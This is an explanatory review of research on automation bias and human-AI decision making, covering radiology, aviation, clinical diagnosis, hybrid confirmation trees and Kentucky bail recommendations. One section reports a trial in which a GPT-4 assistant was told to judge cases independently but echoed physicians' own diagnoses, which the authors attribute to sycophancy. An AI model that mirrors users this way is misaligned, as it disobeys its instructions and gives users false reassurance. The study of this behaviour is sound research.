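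Telling users the rule would prevent this particular mistake, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Buçinca and colleagues' system makes the choice explicit, because its reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

The designer picks λ, the weight on learning. In the first experiment, the choice between λ = 0 and λ = 1 changed how well people with low Need for Cognition did on their own afterwards by 10 percentage points. A company that earns money from immediate accuracy has little reason to choose the higher value. A company that profits from particular decisions could go further and withhold only the advice against those decisions, even if all the advice it showed was true.

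A rule for when to give advice can also go out of date. Noti and Chen trained theirs on people who had never seen the algorithm's advice, but participants' first answers changed as they used the system. Because the system used each first answer as an input, it gave less advice as those answers came closer to the algorithm's accuracy. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would not adjust to such changes, and it would also need revising whenever a better model replaced the old one.

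## Experiments with pilots, radiologists and physicians

Most of these experiments used lay participants, who had little expertise to weigh against an aid's advice. Pilots and doctors have a great deal of expertise, and their mistakes can kill people. Experiments with trained operators began in aviation and air defence, where designers had to choose between displays that describe a problem and displays that give an instruction.

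### Describing the problem or giving the order

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave 32 participants in an air-defence task status information, a recommendation, both, or neither. When the support was wrong, performance dropped more among people who had only the recommendation than among those who had only the status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made a similar comparison in a flight simulator. Their 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave the action to take. The difference between the displays matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tail stall by pulling back.

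The researchers made the aid wrong on some approaches. Either display helped pilots handle the ice when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless designers can be sure an aid is perfectly reliable.

A status display such as "ice on the tail" gives a verdict about a fact, which can be wrong. The experiment therefore compares a factual verdict, not evidence alone, with a recommendation. One plausible reason for the result is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies. A pilot who is told the response can skip that step, which saves time that matters in a stall. If command displays help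 more than status displays when they are right, the better choice depends on how often the aid fails, as it did with the fact-checkers' quotations. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a similar test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

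| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. But every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the table cannot show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how they use a real product.

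In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. The numbers are small, but the results are consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects people, and here the protection was complete for the most experienced group.

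An AI's failure to flag a cancer can also lead readers to miss it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. In such cases, the AI's verdict affects what people look at as well as what they conclude, so they may never gather the evidence that would have contradicted it.

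### Why good predictions did not help on average

Experiments with many wrong suggestions exaggerate the harm an aid would do in a hospital, where most of its suggestions would be right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used a real AI with its natural mix of right and wrong predictions. They found that radiologists fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's.

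In one experiment, researchers hired 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Some X-rays came alone, and others came with the AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them.

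The radiologists moved their own probabilities toward the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. With its help, their assessments improved when the AI was very confident, but got worse when it was uncertain or when they were confident themselves. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone cannot explain the losses, because someone who gives good information too little weight still benefits from it, though less than they could. The losses appear only if people also treat the AI's reading and their own reading of the same X-ray as independent.

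In one version of the experiment, radiologists always assessed a patient alone before they saw the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this order affected the quality of the assessments, though radiologists became faster with practice. They concluded that the best policy would assign most patients to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, so with a current system the best policy would probably assign more cases to the AI, as the same researchers' later estimates for fact-checking suggest.

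### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes specialists rely more on an aid. They put a 10-second countdown on half of the images, both when their pathology experts worked alone and when the experts saw the program's estimate.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Expert with the program's estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |

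Experts who had the program and worked under a countdown were closer to the truth than experts who had neither the program nor a countdown. Among experts who had the program, those under the countdown relied on it more. When the program's estimate was 10 points higher, their final estimate tended to be 4.8 points higher, compared with 4.1 points for experts without the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the increase as stronger anchoring, but an ideal reasoner would also have relied more on the program, because the countdown made the experts' own judgment less precise and left the program's unchanged. If precision falls with the square of the average error, and 0.41 was the right weight for experts to give the program without the countdown, then the right weight with the countdown is about 0.47, almost exactly what the hurried experts gave.

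The experiment also lacked a group that repeated the task without the program, so some of the changes that seem to show its influence may have had other causes. An expert who first put a 40% slide at 20% might well come closer to 40% on a second look without any help. If the program's estimate was also near 40%, the statistical analysis would attribute the change to the program. Some of the experts who crossed the 25% line to the wrong side, where the program's estimate was, might also have done so without seeing it.

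In 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown, and 19 of 280 without it, experts crossed to the wrong side of the threshold that decides whether a DNA test will work. With the countdown, they ended up further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Overall, experts crossed to the program's side correctly in 29 estimates and wrongly in 38. A program can therefore reduce the average error and still cause more harm than good at that threshold. More experienced experts relied on the program less, whether or not it was right.

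### Radiologists who read before the AI

Unlike these experiments, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) was designed to compare the AI-first and human-first orders. Its participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. An earlier experiment by Fogliato with lay participants had detected no effect of order.

Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight saw them only after recording their answers, which they could then revise. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the right answer, and chose X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed.

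| | AI alone | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Real findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Reported findings that were real | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| AI flags followed | – | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | – | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | – | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill here because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%, more than either group of radiologists. The groups also differed in the share of reported findings that were real, which is a more informative measure, but that difference was not statistically significant.

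Both groups did better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was larger for the AI-first group. On clear-cut findings, the AI-first group scored 2 points higher than the human-first group when the AI was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong. Because the AI was right far more often than wrong, the AI-first group did slightly better overall on these findings.

The difference in how often radiologists followed the flags, 71% against 65%, was only weakly significant (p = 0.07, one-sided). Findings close to the 60% cut-off provide better evidence. The AI was almost equally confident in findings at 59% and 60%, but only those at 60% got a red triangle. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for human-first radiologists. The human-first group changed almost none of its answers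 after seeing the triangles, so its 15-point jump must come mostly from differences between the X-rays. Subtracting it from the AI-first group's 28-point jump leaves 13 points, a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

This effect was concentrated in less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need immediate care, AI-first radiologists reported it 76% of the time and human-first radiologists 65% of the time. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined critical findings more carefully regardless of what the AI displayed. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

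Human-first radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most answers already matched the AI's, but the radiologists revised only about 5% of those that didn't. Judging from the published accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the cases where their final answers differed from its own. They therefore rejected a great deal of advice that would have improved their answers, at least by the standard of the majority view.

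The researchers also asked radiologists to mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the human-first group. Individual radiologists varied a lot, and some never asked for a second opinion.

Human-first radiologists found the AI useful on 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They also felt that it slowed them down more, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Most of these comparisons are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they lacked the clinical history that had helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

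### Physicians and a chatbot

A language model can discuss a case and criticise the doctor's reasoning, as well as flag a finding. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting a customised version of GPT-4 before and after physicians assessed a case themselves. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

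In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before they answered. In the human-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on both. These physicians then had to revise or confirm their answers.

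The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The human-first group averaged 75% before it saw the AI's answers and 82% afterward. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was also not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which is close to its median.

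The 75% baseline comes from first drafts, so some of the human-first group's later improvement could come from a second look at the case, which might have helped a little even without an AI.

AI-first physicians scored 8.9% higher than human-first physicians on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that determine treatment (p = 0.026). This was a secondary outcome, covering 4 of the 19 points. The test appears to have treated each case as a separate observation, though each physician answered several, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

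Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis made much more use of it than the veterinary radiologists had. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a red triangle, whereas the physicians got written criticism of their own reasoning and had to confirm or change each answer. The physicians had also volunteered for a trial of an AI, and 91% of all its participants were already open to using one for complex reasoning. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

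Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' improvement to the collaborative design. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), with the same cases and scoring, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because nearly a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

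### The AI's anchoring on the physician

Physicians who were asked to answer first formed their judgment without the AI's influence, but their answers could then influence the AI. The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, often resembled what the physician had just written. Everett and colleagues then examined 58 cases, 29 from each group.

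In the human-first group, the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. To find out how often this would happen without copying, the researchers compared human-first physicians' answers with the AI's analyses of the same cases in the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen any physician's answer. In this comparison, the AI's list included all three diagnoses in 3% of cases. For next steps, the overlap was 52% in the human-first group and 24% in the comparison.

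The AI had been instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. Everett and colleagues relate its failure to do so to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Earlier research links sycophancy to training that rewards answers people like.

This analysis was not planned in advance, and its 58 cases involved only two patients. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether two entries meant the same thing. Still, the difference between 14 full matches out of 29 and 1 out of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in next steps is less certain.

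A second opinion that the AI has copied from the physician adds no information, as with the two flags in the rare-disease example, and the physician cannot tell from the screen that it is a copy. In the trial, 97% of the human-first physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas again.

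Copying also makes the two orders harder to compare. Human-first physicians may have scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps because they held on to their first answers, because the AI gave them fewer new ideas, or both. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

A designer can keep the AI's analysis and the physician's answer independent by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the answer, and hiding the analysis until the physician has finished. Fogliato and colleagues' image classifier worked this way, since it produced its findings from the X-ray alone. If a chatbot receives the case and the physician's opinion in one message, the opinion may still influence its analysis, even if it is instructed to ignore it.

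### Why people leave good advice unused

When people judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation, the AI cannot influence where they look or how they interpret what they see. A radiologist who reads a mammogram first will look for cancer in places the AI did not flag, and will form a separate opinion. If that opinion differs from the AI's, the radiologist must choose between the two after just committing to one.

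Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why people who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation seldom change their answers. People are reluctant to abandon finished work, and they tend to interpret new information as support for what they already think. Kirkebøen and colleagues found that people regret a decision more after reversing it, even when the reversal improves the outcome. Reconsidering also interrupts the work, because a radiologist who has finished an X-ray has to reopen the case, remember what led to each answer and look again. A radiologist who sees the AI's flags from the start considers them during a single reading.

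In the 100-case example, a person who changed their answer in only 5% of the disagreements, as Fogliato's human-first radiologists did, would change one or two answers. Their first answers would be entirely independent of the aid, but they would still score about 70, the same as without it.

Having people judge first does not always have this effect. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial often improved their answers, and those studied by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues were most accurate when they diagnosed first. The effect may depend on how much effort people put into resolving disagreements with the AI, which a designer can influence. Cognitive forcing usually makes people think before they see the advice, but the veterinary radiologists had already judged the case and needed a reason to reconsider it.

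Fogliato and colleagues propose still showing the AI's recommendation first, but asking radiologists to write down their reasons or get a colleague's opinion when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding. This would make radiologists less likely to ignore good advice, but it would also make disagreeing harder. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to type a correction whenever they rejected the AI's figure accepted more of its errors. If a hospital keeps the written reasons, doctors also have more reason to fear blame for wrongly overriding the AI.

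A hospital could instead have the radiologist record an answer before seeing the AI's, then give a reason for keeping or changing it whenever the two disagree. The radiologist would take a second look at each disagreement, and switching to the AI's answer would be no easier than keeping the original one. This would take more time, and none of these experiments tested it.

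## Pooled studies and the alternative of combining independent judgments

The experiments so far differ in task, aid and participants, so none can show whether people usually gain from an aid. A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to one scale and averages them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

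The scale is a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.23). In the 100-case example, the person who follows the aid in half of the disagreements shows the same pattern.

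The second comparison is strict. When people and an AI are about equally good, chance partly decides which one scores higher in an experiment. The higher score therefore includes some luck, which makes the loss look slightly larger than it is. Luck cannot explain the losses in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

### Who is better alone

When the AI was better than people alone, people with AI did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so always following the AI would have been more accurate. On bird images, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

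Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The 100-case example supports part of this, because people gain from a weaker aid only if they can tell when it is right. If the scores are swapped, so that the person is right in 80 cases and the aid in 70, following the aid in a random half of the disagreements gives 75 correct answers, five fewer than the person would get alone. But skill may not be the only reason people could tell when the aid was right about birds. A bird's markings are visible in the picture, whereas a fake review has no obvious feature that a reader can check.

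When people chose from fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

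In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The meta-analysis therefore provides a lot of evidence about advice compared with no advice, but little about whether the same people would have done better with the AI's verdict hidden.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies.

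| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that included the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Fewer than one in ten of the newer results included how the AI scored on its own, so most of these experiments cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's performance. The −0.35 comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over unaided people, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished.

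AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. A model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted figures. The researchers describe their checks as small, and two models can make the same mistake.

Two findings differ from those of 2024. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), and giving the person and the AI different parts of the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour. These findings are correlations from many separate tests, with no correction for multiple testing, and experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

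### When the automation fails

Researchers have long studied how much of a job a machine should do. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages that a system can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital examples could be an alert about a symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and an automatic infusion pump.

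More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Performance after a breakdown was most likely to suffer once the system went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is the boundary between a factual verdict and a recommendation. This is consistent with the result for the pilots with status and command displays, whose experiment was one of the 18.

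There is less evidence on breakdowns than on normal operation, because only about half of the experiments measured performance during them. Breakdowns also differ from bad advice, because operators know something is wrong when their system stops working. A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing undetected errors. In a simulated air traffic control task, people with less automation were faster to resolve aircraft conflicts that the automation had missed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems.

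### A second person instead of advice

In most of the arrangements described so far, one person weighs their own judgment against the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. At least one person has therefore chosen each final answer, and nobody sees the AI's verdict before judging.

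Suppose each person is right with probability p_H, the AI is right with probability p_AI, and all the judgments are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability p_H·p_AI.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability p_H(1−p_AI)p_H.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H.

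accuracy of the tree = p_H·p_AI + p_H(1−p_AI)p_H + (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the three terms are 0.638, 0.084 and 0.159. They add up to about 0.88, so the tree is more accurate than either people or the AI alone. A majority vote of three people would be right 84% of the time and need about 2.4 human judgments per case, compared with 1.3 for the tree.

The tree gives the same answer as a majority vote of two people and the AI, so it overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. In 1,000 cases, this corrects 84 of the AI's errors and changes 53 of its right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 31 correct answers.

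Two independent people who are each right 75% of the time are right 90% of the time when they agree. They should therefore not overrule an AI that is right more than 90% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree, which lets two people who agree overrule the AI, would be right only 92% of the time.

### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

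The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. In four of the datasets, the uncertainty interval for the gain included zero.

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each arrangement led to the right answer in those cases.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person advised by the AI | Second person breaks the tie |
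|---|---|---|
| The AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, rejecting 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice. Unlike a tie-breaker, they had already judged the same case alone in six of the ten datasets, which may have made them more attached to their answers, as seems to have happened with the veterinary radiologists.

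With these rates, the advised person in the 100-case example would score about 75 and the tree about 79. This four-point difference is close to the one Berger and colleagues found, but always following the aid would still score 80.

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.89 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

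One dataset was close to this point. It used political headlines and ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 52% because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The tree's estimated advantage on this dataset was 3 points, but the uncertainty range ran from a 4-point loss to a 10-point gain.

### Compared with advice and explanations

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 displays that added something to the AI's advice, usually an explanation. They report that the tree was better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three.

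Three of the 11 wins were against displays that showed highlighted words, a heatmap or examples without the AI's verdict. These came from Lai and Tan's hotel review study, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The tree beat these displays by a wide margin, probably because it used the AI's answer, which the displays left out.

The other 13 displays showed the verdict. The tree was clearly better than only one of them, an explained diagnosis of skin cancer given to dermatologists. It also did better than seven others, but the margins of uncertainty included zero. It did worse than three, all on the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker was little better than a coin toss. The evidence that the tree beats plain advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats explained advice.

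### The cost of a second opinion

By the main count, the tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% of cases in the easiest dataset and in 49% in the hardest. In the supplementary table, the figure is 20% for experienced colonoscopists. Each tie takes a second person's time, which may be scarce. The comparison with advice is therefore uneven, since the tree can involve two people, while the advised person works alone. A fairer test would also bring in a second person whenever an advised person disagreed with the AI.

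A hospital could save the time of its best people by using them only to break ties. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the first person came from the weakest group and the tie-breaker from the strongest, the tree did 17 points better than AI advice. When the tie-breaker came from the weakest group, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice, depending on the first person's group. A tie-breaker of unknown skill could therefore make the tree worse than advice.

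Nobody in these datasets worked in a tree. In a real hospital, the first doctor might take less care because a colleague would catch some of the errors, and the second would know that the case was disputed. If staff told the second doctor which answer was the AI's, that doctor would again be judging with AI advice.

### Errors that people and the AI share

The formula assumes independent errors, but the table shows they were not. Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong, so cases that were hard for the AI also tended to be hard for people.

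Suppose again that people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, but people are right on only half of the cases the AI gets wrong and on 79% of the cases it gets right. In 1,000 cases, two people would now jointly correct about 37 of the AI's errors and overturn about 37 of its right answers. The tree would be right 85% of the time, the same as the AI alone, so the whole gain disappears even though the people and the AI are each as accurate as before.

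Agreement is also less reassuring when the AI and the first person make the same errors, because the tree never sends those cases to a second person. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases and the first person disagreed with it in about 13%. So both were wrong in roughly one case in ten, and the tree accepted their answer.

In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such overlap reduces the gain. They modelled the overlap by letting the AI and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer. When copying was frequent, no combination of accuracies let the tree beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people.

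They also tested the tree on six datasets, two of them forecasts of geopolitical events. It beat a three-person majority vote in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. One reason is that in five of the six, people shared more errors with one another than with the machine. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six. The forecasters were online recruits rather than specialists. The researchers also converted the forecasters' probabilities to yes or no, which discards much of what a decision-maker would want from a forecast.

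An organisation that has to keep people in charge can also adjust the tree to reduce the mistakes it most wants to avoid. If the AI flags a skin lesion as cancer even at a very low probability, one doctor's suspicion is enough for a positive result. If the AI flags almost nothing, both doctors have to suspect cancer. A majority vote of three people can't be adjusted in this way.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* points out that people and AI may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. The overlap could grow if people consult language models before giving their supposedly separate answers. If a first doctor and a tie-breaker both ask the same chatbot, they may repeat its error, and the tree would still count their answers as independent.

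## Recommendations in courts, child protection and finance

Berger and colleagues could score every arrangement because each case in their datasets had a known answer, which court cases often lack. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court eventually learns whether he came back for his hearing and whether police arrested him again, but if the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the official's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a child protection office that dismisses a call may never learn what was happening in the home.

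McLaughlin and Spiess argue that fear of blame can push officials toward mistakes that nobody sees. But detention also harms defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### A recommendation added to an existing score

Most courts that adopt a risk score adopt a recommendation with it, so researchers cannot tell which changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them at different times, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

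Within a day of an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer had already scored the defendant using a 12-question checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past failure to appear in court could add 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

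In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a deposit required before release. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

There was no randomised experiment, so Albright compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences.

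Albright also made a narrower comparison, between defendants with nearly identical scores. After the law, defendants with 13 points were recommended for release without money bail, and those with 14 were not. But defendants with 13 points were also labelled moderate risk and those with 14 high risk, and prior felony convictions were more common at 14 points. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap between the two groups from the later one.

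| Gap in the rate of release without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so a change of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

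The recommendation may not account for the whole effect. Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the call, and afterwards they had to mention it, so some judges may have been reacting to hearing the level for the first time. The second row of the table helps separate the two explanations, because people on both sides of that boundary got the same recommendation. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges already heard the level in about 80% of cases. On that basis, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. Albright's March 2024 draft had put the increase at 50%.

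The range is uncertain because the data include less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gaps rough estimates, and because the 80% figure comes from a 2-point difference that was not statistically significant. A separate check supports the main finding. Defendants accused of a misdemeanour who scored zero points were obviously low risk, whatever the officer called them, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

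The judges therefore changed their decisions without learning much new about the defendants. Albright thinks that the recommendation protected them from blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because a judge who releases a defendant on the legislature's advice can share the responsibility if something goes wrong. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or have found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Albright's design separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, but it cannot separate these motives from one another. If the legislature's authority mattered, a recommendation from a software company might have less effect.

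*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests the role of blame more directly. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. A mistaken release does a judge more harm as an election approaches, even though defendants are no more dangerous then. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so there is little sign that following the recommendation more closely made the public safer.

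### Half of the recommendations refused

In laboratory experiments, people often accept a decision aid's wrong answers, but judges in Kentucky often departed from the recommendations they were given. A Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but judges still required money from about half of them, down from about two thirds before the law.

This gap partly reflects the threshold the state chose. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing habits would have applied only to scores below 4, not below 14. Judges who refused the recommendation may therefore have agreed with the score but disagreed with the legislature about how many people should go free.

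It is also unclear whether the judges' decisions improved, because Albright measured only what judges decided, not whether the decisions were right. A lenient bail decision also does not always keep someone out of jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built around risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates. The two findings are compatible if, for example, many defendants who now avoided money bail would previously have paid it and gone home.

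Another possible reason is that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges who resist risk assessments, criticises studies that assume officials rely on these tools uncritically. It also reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. A tool that makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score can still have this effect if judges follow it more readily for some defendants than for others.

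### A randomised trial in Dane County

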